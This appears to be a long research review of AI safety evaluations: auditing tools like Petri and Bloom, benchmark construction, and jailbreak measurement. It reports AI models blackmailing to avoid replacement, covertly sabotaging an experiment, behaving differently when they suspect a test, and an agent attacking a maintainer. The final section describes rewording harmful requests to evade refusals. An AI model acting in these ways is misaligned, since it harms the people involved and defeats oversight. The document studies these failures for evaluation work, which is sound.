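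The first release came with 111 seeds and results for 14 models. Version 2.0 ran 181 seeds with two auditors and three judges, which gave 1,086 scores per model. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, and Anthropic calls that number "largely arbitrary". Adding 50 more seeds about deception would raise a model's average deception score even if the model hadn't changed.

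Anthropic tested whether its internal version of Petri can find a model known to be bad (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The test used three versions of Claude trained to sabotage Anthropic's own work and two benign models. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who didn't know which model was which then had two hours to study the results, and classified all five correctly.

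Without the researcher, Petri identified only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had almost always flagged sabotage in the individual transcripts, but the evidence disappeared when Petri averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of erratic behaviour. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A benchmark that publishes only averages would presumably also have missed them. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the exercise easier.

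Petri is for finding behaviours, and its companion Bloom is for measuring how often one of them occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, divide the work into four stages:

1. In the understanding stage, a model reads a description of the behaviour, with example transcripts if there are any, and writes a fuller account of what to look for.
2. In the ideation stage, it invents scenarios that could bring out the behaviour.
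3. In the rollout stage, it plays the user and simulates the tools while the target model responds.
4. In the judgment stage, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and another model summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. To validate this measure, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or growing ever more cheerful, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom gave clearly different scores for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts. That figure probably overstates the agreement somewhat, because the developers had refined the judge's instructions partly by correcting Opus's mistakes.

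Detecting a deliberately induced behaviour is easier than measuring a faint natural tendency, and the initial choices strongly affect the result. Bloom's test of self-preservation started from a transcript of the blackmail study, so its new scenarios aren't independent of the old one. In a test of models' bias towards their own work, adding a single example raised the measured rates. The result also depends on which model runs the conversations. Models told to grow more cheerful scored about six points above ordinary ones with most of the models tried in that role, but only one point above with GPT-5.

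Rankings were sometimes unstable as well. When the developers varied how much reasoning Bloom's own models did, the agreement between the rankings of four Claude models was only 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased, but the other three changed places. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues therefore ask users to publish the full starting configuration with every Bloom score. Users can also set how varied the scenarios are. At a setting of 0.2, a set of 50 scenarios contains ten distinct ideas, each in five versions.

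Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later built Bloom into Petri and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so the tool's future no longer depends on a company whose models it tests.

### Why Claude's blackmail score fell to zero

Anthropic first reported the blackmail in the system card for Claude 4 and kept the scenario as a test for later models. According to the company's summary page *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. By the rule of three, 100 runs without blackmail would show only that the rate in this scenario is below about 3%. But the fall in the blackmail rate from 96% still needs an explanation. The models may have changed in general, learned how to behave in this kind of scenario, or recognised the test.

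In the longer research post of the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compare training close to the test with training far from it. Most of their experiments started from Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). They first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted temptation, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of text reduced it to about 1%.

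The distant training used conversations in which a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. The assistant in these examples faces no threat to its existence and has no company to betray. This training matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it did better on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve behaviour on measures that Anthropic had held out of training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on near-copies is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

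Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on near-copies of the blackmail test. Both released models score at or near zero for blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves far more often in situations unlike its training. A buyer who saw only the blackmail scores would think the two equally safe.

The effect of recognising the test is harder to assess. In the original study, Anthropic ran a version of the scenario 500 times with an added instruction telling Claude Opus 4 to first decide whether it was in a test. The model concluded that the situation was real in 21.4% of runs and blackmailed in 55.1% of those. It concluded that it was in a test in 64.8% of runs and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. These figures don't prove that its belief caused the difference, because the runs were grouped by the model's own conclusion rather than assigned at random. More careful reasoning, for instance, might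 lead it both to suspect a test and to reject blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

But even if the model had blackmailed Kyle every time it reached no conclusion, the overall rate would have been just under 30%, compared with at least 86% without the instruction. So asking the model to consider whether it was in a test removed most of the blackmail, and newer models often consider this without a prompt. In Bloom's tests of 16 models, only Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly mentioned that they might be in an evaluation. The first three are also among the earliest Claude models with blackmail scores at or near zero. Later models may also have been trained on descriptions of the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 partly because both had finished that stage of training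 before Anthropic published the scenario.

A better way to test this explanation is to make the scenarios more realistic and see whether misbehaviour rises. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter that rejects implausible moves by the auditor. Together these reduced Claude models' remarks about being in a test by a median of 47.3%, while rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. A judge asked to pick the real conversation over an audit then chose the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The target models' rate of cheating on coding tasks didn't change significantly.

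These results count against the idea that most good scores come from models recognising the test, but they don't settle whether this happens in the blackmail scenario. Neither experiment focused on that scenario, which is now famous, and a model can suspect a test without saying so. The added realism also caused some models to miss the opportunities for misbehaviour, which Anthropic had hidden among more ordinary material. Missing them lowers a model's misbehaviour score without making the model safer.

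A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave well. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, gave agents the chance to sabotage an AI experiment that the agents had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In 12 of the 20 runs it mentioned that it might be in a test, and secret sabotage was about as common in those runs (7 of 12) as in the rest (4 of 8). Suspicion could therefore make a score too high or too low, and researchers can't correct for it by assuming that every model behaves better when watched.

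The evidence for a real change is strongest for Opus 4.5 and later Claude models, because training that looked nothing like the test improved both the test score and results on wider audits. Training on near-copies of the test explains much of Sonnet 4.5's score. Kutasov and colleagues caution that the zero result reflects performance on their current tests and does not guarantee anything about other situations.

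### What a contrived scenario can prove

In the blackmail scenario, an agent has sole charge of everyone's email on the day of its replacement, the inbox reveals an affair, and the agent has nobody to consult. Few companies would allow such a situation, and Anthropic agreed that its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur. Fortune (2025) quoted the company's researchers' explanation that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer other options.

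None of this undermines the claim that the behaviour is possible. As with a jailbreak, one reproduced case establishes that, however far-fetched the setting and however rare the behaviour may be in use. The controls strengthen the evidence. When Anthropic removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, so the behaviour can persist despite a direct prohibition.

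It is less clear what the behaviour reveals about the model. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the agent had a name other than Claude. Petri's first users at Anthropic saw something similar in tests of whether agents would report a company's wrongdoing, where some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. An agent that harms someone because the story seems to call for it is still dangerous, but it may need a different remedy from an agent that does so to preserve itself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, which Kutasov and colleagues found effective, would make sense if the model is following a story but might do little if it is trying to preserve itself.

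The defence also doesn't justify using the rates to rank models or predict harm. Lynch and colleagues, who looked for new failures after Claude's blackmail scores had improved, say so explicitly. They adjusted the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody found a version that would lead it to sabotage. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank models by how often it occurs.

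When Anthropic published the blackmail study, it knew of no comparable behaviour in real use. Lynch and colleagues have since pointed to one case. After a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's contribution, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This single incident doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs, because nobody has counted the agents that accepted a similar rejection.

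## Surveys and interviews on who writes the items and what they cover

Large companies and prize contests produced most of the tests described so far, but university researchers contribute most of the safety datasets that anyone can download, according to *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open datasets. Three newer studies, one based on interviews and two on large collections of papers, examine how such benchmarks are made. They give good reason to expect item generation bias, the distortion that comes from who or what wrote a benchmark's items and how they were written.

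### Who writes the items

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use datasets for red teaming language models. They searched mainly two websites where researchers share data and code, found 107 suitable people, ranked them by how widely others had downloaded or cited their work, and invited 76. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and one was in high school. Nine worked in the United States and the rest in seven other countries. All had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 people they invited from industry agreed, so the interviews provide very little evidence about red teams inside AI companies.

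The interviewees' training affected what they thought red teaming was. Twenty treated it as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts for many different ones that work. The other two came from language processing and treated it as detecting offensive or self-contradictory replies. Neither approach begins with the people who might be harmed, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report that interviewees tended to picture a generic user rather than, say, a child or an older person. None had worked on red teaming with an expert from outside computer science, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional. If people like these wrote the shop's refund items, they would probably think of clever wordings first, whereas a fraud investigator might start with stolen accounts or customers who send back empty boxes.

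All four interviewers trained in the study of how people use technology, and they acknowledge that this made them attentive to context and to vulnerable users. Security engineers might have reported different complaints, though they would presumably have recorded the same facts about training and collaborators.

Academics also dominate benchmark-making outside safety. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences by 2024. About half had only academic authors, and about 7% had only industry authors. Companies often release benchmarks without going through a conference, so their real share is probably higher. Only 8% of the benchmarks concern alignment, so the review is mainly evidence about how researchers build benchmarks in general.

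### Old items as seeds

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues count ten of their interviewees as people who reuse datasets and twelve as people who create them. This understates reuse, because at least four of the creators also drew on older sets. Some interviewees reused datasets because they had found few available when they started. Another wanted to compare a new method fairly with earlier ones, which requires using the same requests. These reasons are sensible, but when a set is reused, its original writers have already decided what counts as harm. Interviewees took requests from AdvBench, BeaverTails (which sorts harmful questions into 14 categories) and similar collections. They rarely challenged the definitions in these sets.

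People who reuse existing items also make choices that readers may not notice. One selected mostly requests about illegal acts, which seemed to them the most important and "most straightforward", and gave less weight to fake news about celebrities. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a popular set of harmful requests, because he disagreed with their labels. Two papers that report results on HarmBench may therefore have used different items. A third found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions listed in BeaverTails were rewordings of one another.

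A fourth interviewee used an OpenAI moderation tool to search existing conversations, then kept the prompts whose replies Meta's Llama Guard classifier marked as harmful. This method selects on failure, but it excludes any harm that either tool misses, however many users encounter it.

Reuse is common in the larger sample too. Roughly 40% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed reuse items from older benchmarks, 43% contain items that their authors wrote by hand, and 31% contain items that a language model generated. About 12% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items are easy to obtain. The share that used any convenience sampling is unclear, because the paper gives 27% in one passage and implies 39% in another.

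Other percentages in the review are also less certain than they look. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their answers about sampling methods overlapped by only 38% on average. The review reports that 78% of papers define what they measure and that about half of the definitions are contested, with "harmlessness" as one example. But the two reviewers agreed on whether a paper contained a definition only 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if each had answered by tossing a coin. They agreed more often on more concrete questions, such as the form of answer a benchmark requires.

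*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) shows how careful selection of seed prompts can still narrow a test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tried about 12,000 public prompts from its earlier benchmark AILuminate on 12 systems, then chose 264, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. The team wanted prompts that still drew some safe behaviour, because a jailbreak needs a safeguard to defeat. This is nearly the opposite of choosing prompts that systems fail, and it makes sense for measuring what a jailbreak adds, but it presumably leaves out requests that most systems already answer harmfully without one. Reviewers also preferred short, direct prompts that were easy to turn into different attacks, so a long, indirect conversation would have had little chance of being chosen.

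### Which risks the items cover

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, coded 210 safety benchmarks from conference papers and preprints. After 160, new batches showed no new patterns, and they coded another 50 to make sure. This is a reasonable way to find the main types of problem, but it doesn't produce a random sample, and they describe their exact counts as "indicative trends". One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. They don't report how often the two agreed.

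They classified the risks with the Rumsfeld matrix, named after the US defence secretary who popularised the phrase "known unknowns". It sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Category | Meaning | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | A documented failure, usually with fixed triggers | 170 (81%) | Prompts that tend to produce toxic language |
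| Known unknowns | An expected kind of failure whose exact form is unclear | 33 (16%) | Programs that search for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns | A problem that other fields have documented but safety testers overlook | 5 (2%) | Self-driving systems in unfamiliar conditions |
| Unknown unknowns | A failure that nobody foresaw | 2 (1%) | AI agents that start to copy one another |

The counts depend heavily on what the coders looked at. The coders put AdvBench, a fixed list of prompts, among the known unknowns, perhaps because the paper that introduced it also presented a way to search for new attacks. Anthropic's open-ended conversations from 2022 appear to be among the known knowns. One of the two benchmarks in the last row is the set of model-written questions by Perez and colleagues, which the coders also marked as fixed and single-turn. Writing and running those questions revealed behaviour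 nobody had expected, but anyone who reuses them now is testing for known behaviours such as sycophancy. If the coders had judged only the finished items, the share of known knowns would probably have been higher than 81%.

The list includes a few entries that aren't AI safety benchmarks, such as a method for translating C programs into Rust, a study of insecure software packages and an article on children's data rights. Removing them would barely change the 81%, but the article on children is one of only five unknown knowns.

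A fixed item can hardly test for an unforeseen failure, because whoever writes its scoring rule has to specify what failure looks like. The 81% therefore also doesn't show that benchmark authors have been careless. Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can list the unknowns, but argue that benchmark makers should invest in open-ended searches and add what they find. Their finding that only 34% of the benchmarks explicitly state which risks they leave out may be more damaging. A paragraph on omissions would take little effort to write, and it would make readers less likely to take a high score as evidence of general safety.

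Authors can also start from a list of harms instead of known failures. AIR-Bench 2024, which Yu and colleagues examine in detail, took its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. The broadest of three earlier benchmarks covered only 71% of the categories at the third level of AIR-Bench's list of risks, with gaps that included automated decision-making and discrimination against protected groups. But AIR-Bench can't include a harm that no regulator or company has written down. A language model wrote most of the prompts and people then reviewed them. Each test is a single exchange.

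One interviewee fixed 22 categories before testing began and could then check that each received some attention. Another collected forum discussions in which people explained how to "tame" a chatbot, and only then sorted the interactions with it into six types of risk. Sorting afterwards can reveal a type of risk that no existing list contains, but another researcher might have sorted the same discussions differently.

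### Languages and countries

Safety researchers work mostly in English. Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications in 2025 and found a large and growing gap between English and other languages, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) and *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026). Even languages with plenty of text for training models receive little attention, and researchers often poorly document which languages they studied.

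Translating English items solves only part of the problem. One interviewee pointed out that "that's a good question" is a normal reply in English but sounds strange in Korean. Another asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use harms the eyes. The English reply exaggerated the danger, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* argues similarly that a model can't learn to recognise harm in Taiwanese Mandarin from translated safety data alone, and must also have absorbed local culture in its original training.

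The country authors have in mind can matter as much as the one they live in. An interviewee in Israel built a set of items about social stigmas by asking people and reading papers. His team then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to them and to people in the United States. The resulting set would suit a product for American users, but a model could pass it and still be prejudiced against groups that face stigma mainly in India or Nigeria.

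### What is easy to score

Yu and colleagues report that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. That figure includes many they coded as only partly binary; roughly half received a plain "yes". Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Single exchanges are also the norm, used in 68% of the benchmarks and by 19 of the 22 interviewees.

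Bean and colleagues found the same preference for simple scoring. In 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed, at least part of the score depends on an exact match with a stored answer, while 17% use a language model as a judge and 13% use human ratings. Fewer than 10% include complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models.

Benchmark makers often have little alternative to automated scoring. One interviewee had run a contest that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Only eight of the 22 used any human evaluation, and most of those eight had no particular criteria for choosing the evaluators. Interviewees also described replies that are hard to mark as pass or fail, such as a refusal followed by the harmful answer, or made-up bomb-making instructions. An author who wants clear verdicts has a reason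 to avoid prompts that produce such replies, although those prompts may be common in use.

A simple average also ignores how often users make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues illustrate this by multiplying the share of each kind that a model doesn't refuse by how common that kind is in WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. Their main table puts the results for sexual content and violence in the wrong rows, so the figures below, for Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Haiku, use the refusal rates from their appendix.

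| Category | Requests refused on the benchmark | Share of WildChat queries | Expected failures to refuse per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The model's failure rate on the benchmark is about nine times as high for sexual content as for self-harm, but the expected number of failures is about a thousand times as high. The calculation assumes that ordinary users phrase their requests much like those in the benchmark, and WildChat's users may not be typical. It also leaves out severity, and one harmful reply to a suicidal person could easily matter more than a thousand explicit stories.

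Yu and colleagues tried to include severity in a small benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. They took the frequency of each problem from a national health survey and based its severity on a clinical scale. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" reply 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice, so it is useful for deciding where to look first but not for counting the people harmed.

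### Whether these habits change scores

None of the three studies compared scores on items written by different kinds of people. Computer scientists and fraud investigators might write very different refund requests, yet ten agents might rank in the same order on both sets. The writers' backgrounds would then matter little to a shop choosing between agents, though they could matter a great deal to one estimating its losses. Similarly, a reused or repetitive set of items might give much the same result as a fresh one, or it might favour models whose developers had trained on the original.

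The two reviews are also limited to what authors reported. Someone may have checked a benchmark against real use and left that out of the paper. In Bean and colleagues' review, 53% of the papers do offer some evidence of validity. To learn whether the writers' background affects scores, researchers would have to give two groups with different backgrounds the same definition of harm, have each write items without seeing the other's, and run the same models on both sets.

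## Experiments on how items are chosen and worded

Researchers can measure how the selection and wording of items affect results by giving the same models two versions of a test. The most thorough experiments on selection date from 2020 and 2021, when language models were far smaller, and they tested reading and simple reasoning, not safety. They show what can go wrong when researchers use one model to select items, but not how much this distorts a current safety score.

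### Filtering out what one model gets right

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 language models in turn to filter four tests of English comprehension and common sense. They partly trained the filter model on the task and extracted its numerical representation of each item. They then fitted many simple classifiers to these representations, removed the items that enough of the classifiers labelled correctly, and repeated the process until few items dropped out. Finally, they tested all 18 models, trained separately, on the remaining items.

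The filtering made the tests much harder. On the full set of MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90%. On the version filtered using the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, where guessing would score about 33%.

The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Models fared worst when they had the same base (the general-purpose network that developers later train for a particular task) as the filter. Nearly all of these models fell several places compared with the unfiltered test, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had few or no places left to fall. If the refund shop builds a benchmark from its current agent's failures, the benchmark may therefore penalise a new agent with the same underlying model more than an equally weak agent from another company.

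Phang and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for some of the reordering. When a filter leaves only items on which every model is close to guessing, luck can change the ranking. On the two common-sense tests, where scores mostly stayed far above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied. But luck should have moved some models up and others down, so it doesn't easily explain the penalty for a shared base.

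Filtering also left a higher share of doubtful items. In two of the tests, five people had labelled each item, and stronger filters left items on which they had agreed less. Some of these items may be truly difficult, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. A safety team that keeps the items models fail also risks keeping faulty ones, because a good response scored by a faulty rule looks like a failure.

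### Questions written to beat a model

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied a method closer to red teaming. People read a passage, wrote a question about it, saw the model's answer and kept trying until the model got one wrong. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each of three increasingly strong models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

They then retrained each model on the same data from a different random starting point. The original models had answered none of the questions written against them exactly right, but the retrained copies answered 11.6% to 18.9% of those in the test sets exactly right. Some of the failures were therefore specific to a single training run, much as some jailbreaks work once and fail on the next try.

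Other failures seem specific to one type of model. After the researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on all the collected questions as well as ordinary ones, RoBERTa led by 55.1% to 52.1% on the questions written against BERT, while BERT led by 43.0% to 41.6% on those written against RoBERTa. The gaps are small, but a buyer who saw only the first set would have picked RoBERTa, and one who saw only the second would have picked BERT.

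These experiments can't separate the effect of writing questions against a model from the effect of keeping only those that fooled it. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, separated the two by randomly assigning writers either to write ordinary questions or to try to fool a model, with a 15-cent bonus for each question that did. All the writers worked from the same passages.

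Both steps changed the mix of questions. In sets of equal size, 148 questions from ordinary writers began with "when", compared with 103 in a random sample from writers trying to fool BERT and 50 among the questions that did fool it. BERT was probably good at dates, so the writers asked about them less, and the selection then removed many of the date questions that remained. Someone who saw only the final set could easily conclude that people seldom ask about dates.

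Selection had the larger effect on the comparison between models. With the same original training, BERT and RoBERTa gave exact answers to 32.5% and 32.7% of the ordinary questions. On the random sample of questions aimed at BERT, they scored 29.6% and 28.6%. On the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 7.3% and BERT scored 0% because of how the researchers chose the questions. This gap also depends on the scoring rule. With partial credit for overlapping words, BERT scored 17.1% and RoBERTa 16.7% on the same questions.

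Kaushik and colleagues mostly studied training. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside tests after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool it. A developer that repairs a model using only red-team findings might similarly get better results on other attacks and worse results elsewhere, though the study did not test safety training.

### Evidence from newer models

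Developers still choose items that models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a very hard academic test, let people submit only questions that several leading models had failed. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a reasoning test, made each task harder until two Google models both scored below 70%.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a fairly close counterpart to the older filtering experiments, studies legal multiple-choice questions that a model can answer from the options alone. The researchers removed such items until Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items. Filtering had removed the clues that Haiku could use but left many that GPT-5.6 could. Scores also seemed to fall more for models whose blind guesses resembled Haiku's, but this pattern rests on 12 data points,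 one of which largely accounts for it.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a safety benchmark on Japanese medical ethics, checks for this kind of bias. Its developers kept only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families had refused, which could make those families look safer. On a ten-point scale, 15 models from the five families scored about 1.1 points higher on average than three models from outside. One statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.30), while a 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.03 to 2.11, just excluding zero. Three outside models are too few to settle whether the selection favoured the five families. The Claude and GPT families account for the whole gap, and the developers attribute their scores to strong safety training.

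Other language models had written the benchmark's conversations. After adjusting for each model's quality and each question's difficulty, the researchers found that Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by a Claude model than on others. Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference. This resembles the penalty for a shared base, but the bias doesn't always go that way. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), each model that both wrote and scored a translation test ranked itself higher than the other models' combined ranking placed it. *Silencer* (2025) reports that some models tend to do worse than expected on model-written tests. A team that uses a single model to write variants therefore can't assume that this will raise related models' scores, or that it will lower them.

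### Choosing attacks with several models

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the dependence on one model. They applied published jailbreak methods to 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, targeting four small open models, to produce a large pool of attacks. They chose 500 of these attacks and ran them on ten other models. They built one benchmark of single messages and another of longer conversations, using four jailbreak methods for each.

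A benchmark's ability to separate models was measured by counting the pairs of models whose 95% intervals for attack success rate didn't overlap. Ten models make 45 pairs. The table gives the results for single messages, with success rates per attack.

| Rule for choosing 500 attacks | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models separated | Original requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
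| Attacks that broke the most development models | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Best attack for each request in turn | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |
| Best attack for each request, then the strongest of the rest | 80.3% | 34 of 45 | 100% |

Choosing the strongest attacks raised the average success rate by nearly 29 percentage points but separated seven fewer pairs of models than random choice did. When most attacks break most models, there is little difference between the models left to measure. Choosing the strongest attacks also left out more than a fifth of the original requests. In longer conversations, however, the strongest attacks separated slightly more pairs than random ones (32 against 31). Still, a team that wants to rank models has little reason to keep only its most successful attacks. Going through the requests in turn gave almost the same separation as random choice and many more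 failures to study.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark was biased against the model families used to develop it. They removed both Llama models, rebuilt the benchmark and retested two other models of that family. The success rates fell by 0.2 and 1.4 percentage points, and neither model changed rank. When they did the same with Gemma, the rates fell by 0.6 and 1.6 points, and one model moved one place. Across five rebuilt versions of the benchmark, including one that shared no attacks with the original, between one and four of the 45 pairs changed order.

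These rankings are much steadier than those Phang and colleagues found. Using several development models may explain part of the difference, but the models' success rates were also much further apart, ranging from 7.0% to at least 97.4%, whereas the filtered MNLI scores of 18 models mostly lay between 35% and 45%. All the versions also started from the same 200 requests, so comparing them can't reveal any bias in the requests themselves.

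*Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) gradually raised the score a question needed to enter its benchmark, and the order of leading models hardly changed. This suggests that a stricter filter need not change a ranking. The result doesn't contradict the older experiments, because the paper varied how strict the filter was rather than which model did the filtering.

### The make-up of AdvBench

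AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests whose statistical power Kaur calculated, comes from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues on attacks that transfer from one model to another. Later benchmarks borrowed from it. For example, 25 of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT came directly from AdvBench.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined how much the requests differ and found the same alarming phrases repeatedly, such as "without getting caught". They then used a small language model to turn each request into a list of numbers and calculated the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. Over 45% of the requests were nearly identical to at least one other at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were at a threshold of 0.99.

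At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of the AdvBench requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AdvBench, because requests for help with crimes are likely to share more wording than mathematics problems do, even when the crimes differ. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% for a mathematics sample of the same size.

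For their experiments, Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of AdvBench requests with a similarity above 0.9, which left 207 of the 520. By the rule of three, a model that refuses 520 independent requests has a failure rate below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. With 207 requests, the limit is about 1.4%. If each group tests only one thing, the duplicates therefore make refusing every request look more than twice as informative as it is.

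### The same requests in less alarming words

Golchin and Wetter then reworded the requests to remove openly alarming language while trying to keep the harmful purpose. On AdvBench, the average attack success rate across ten models, counted per request, rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. On HarmBench, it rose from 10.55% to 79.10%, and on StrongREJECT, which they hadn't used to develop the method, from 3.54% to 88.06%. These figures are for one rewording of each request, before any further attempts at those that failed.

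| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, reworded | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |

The rewording also changed the ranking of the models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest failure rates of the ten on the original HarmBench requests and the highest on the reworded ones. The rank correlation between the two versions, which would be 1 if the order were the same, is about −0.1 on HarmBench and 0.2 on AdvBench. The largest reversals are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o failed on one of the 200 original HarmBench requests and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 17, but after the rewording GPT-4o failed on 178 and Claude on 141.

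Whether these results expose a flaw in the benchmarks depends on whether the reworded requests kept the same purpose. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both reworded the requests and judged the responses. It assessed whether each response served the original harmful purpose, as described by GPT-4o, and whether the details would be of practical use. If a rewording had lost that purpose, the judge was supposed to rate the response as safer. This safeguard is reasonable, but it relied on GPT-5.1 to detect faults in its own rewordings.

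Three human experts rated 100 of the responses, and GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority on safety in 90% of cases (95% interval 83% to 95%). This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem, because one verdict was much more common than the other and a judge that always gave it would also have agreed often. The paper describes no separate human check of the reworded requests. Still, if 17% of all the verdicts were wrong and every error had counted as a success, the AdvBench rate would be about 70% instead of 87.54%. Judging errors of this size can't explain the rise, though they could change the order of models with similar scores.

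The cause of the rise is less certain. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models refuse mainly because of alarming language. But the rewording changed more than individual words, and they also use the method as a jailbreak. The models may have failed to refuse because the alarming words were gone or because the new version disguised the request in other ways. To separate these explanations, researchers could disguise the requests while leaving the alarming words in, and add such words to harmless requests.

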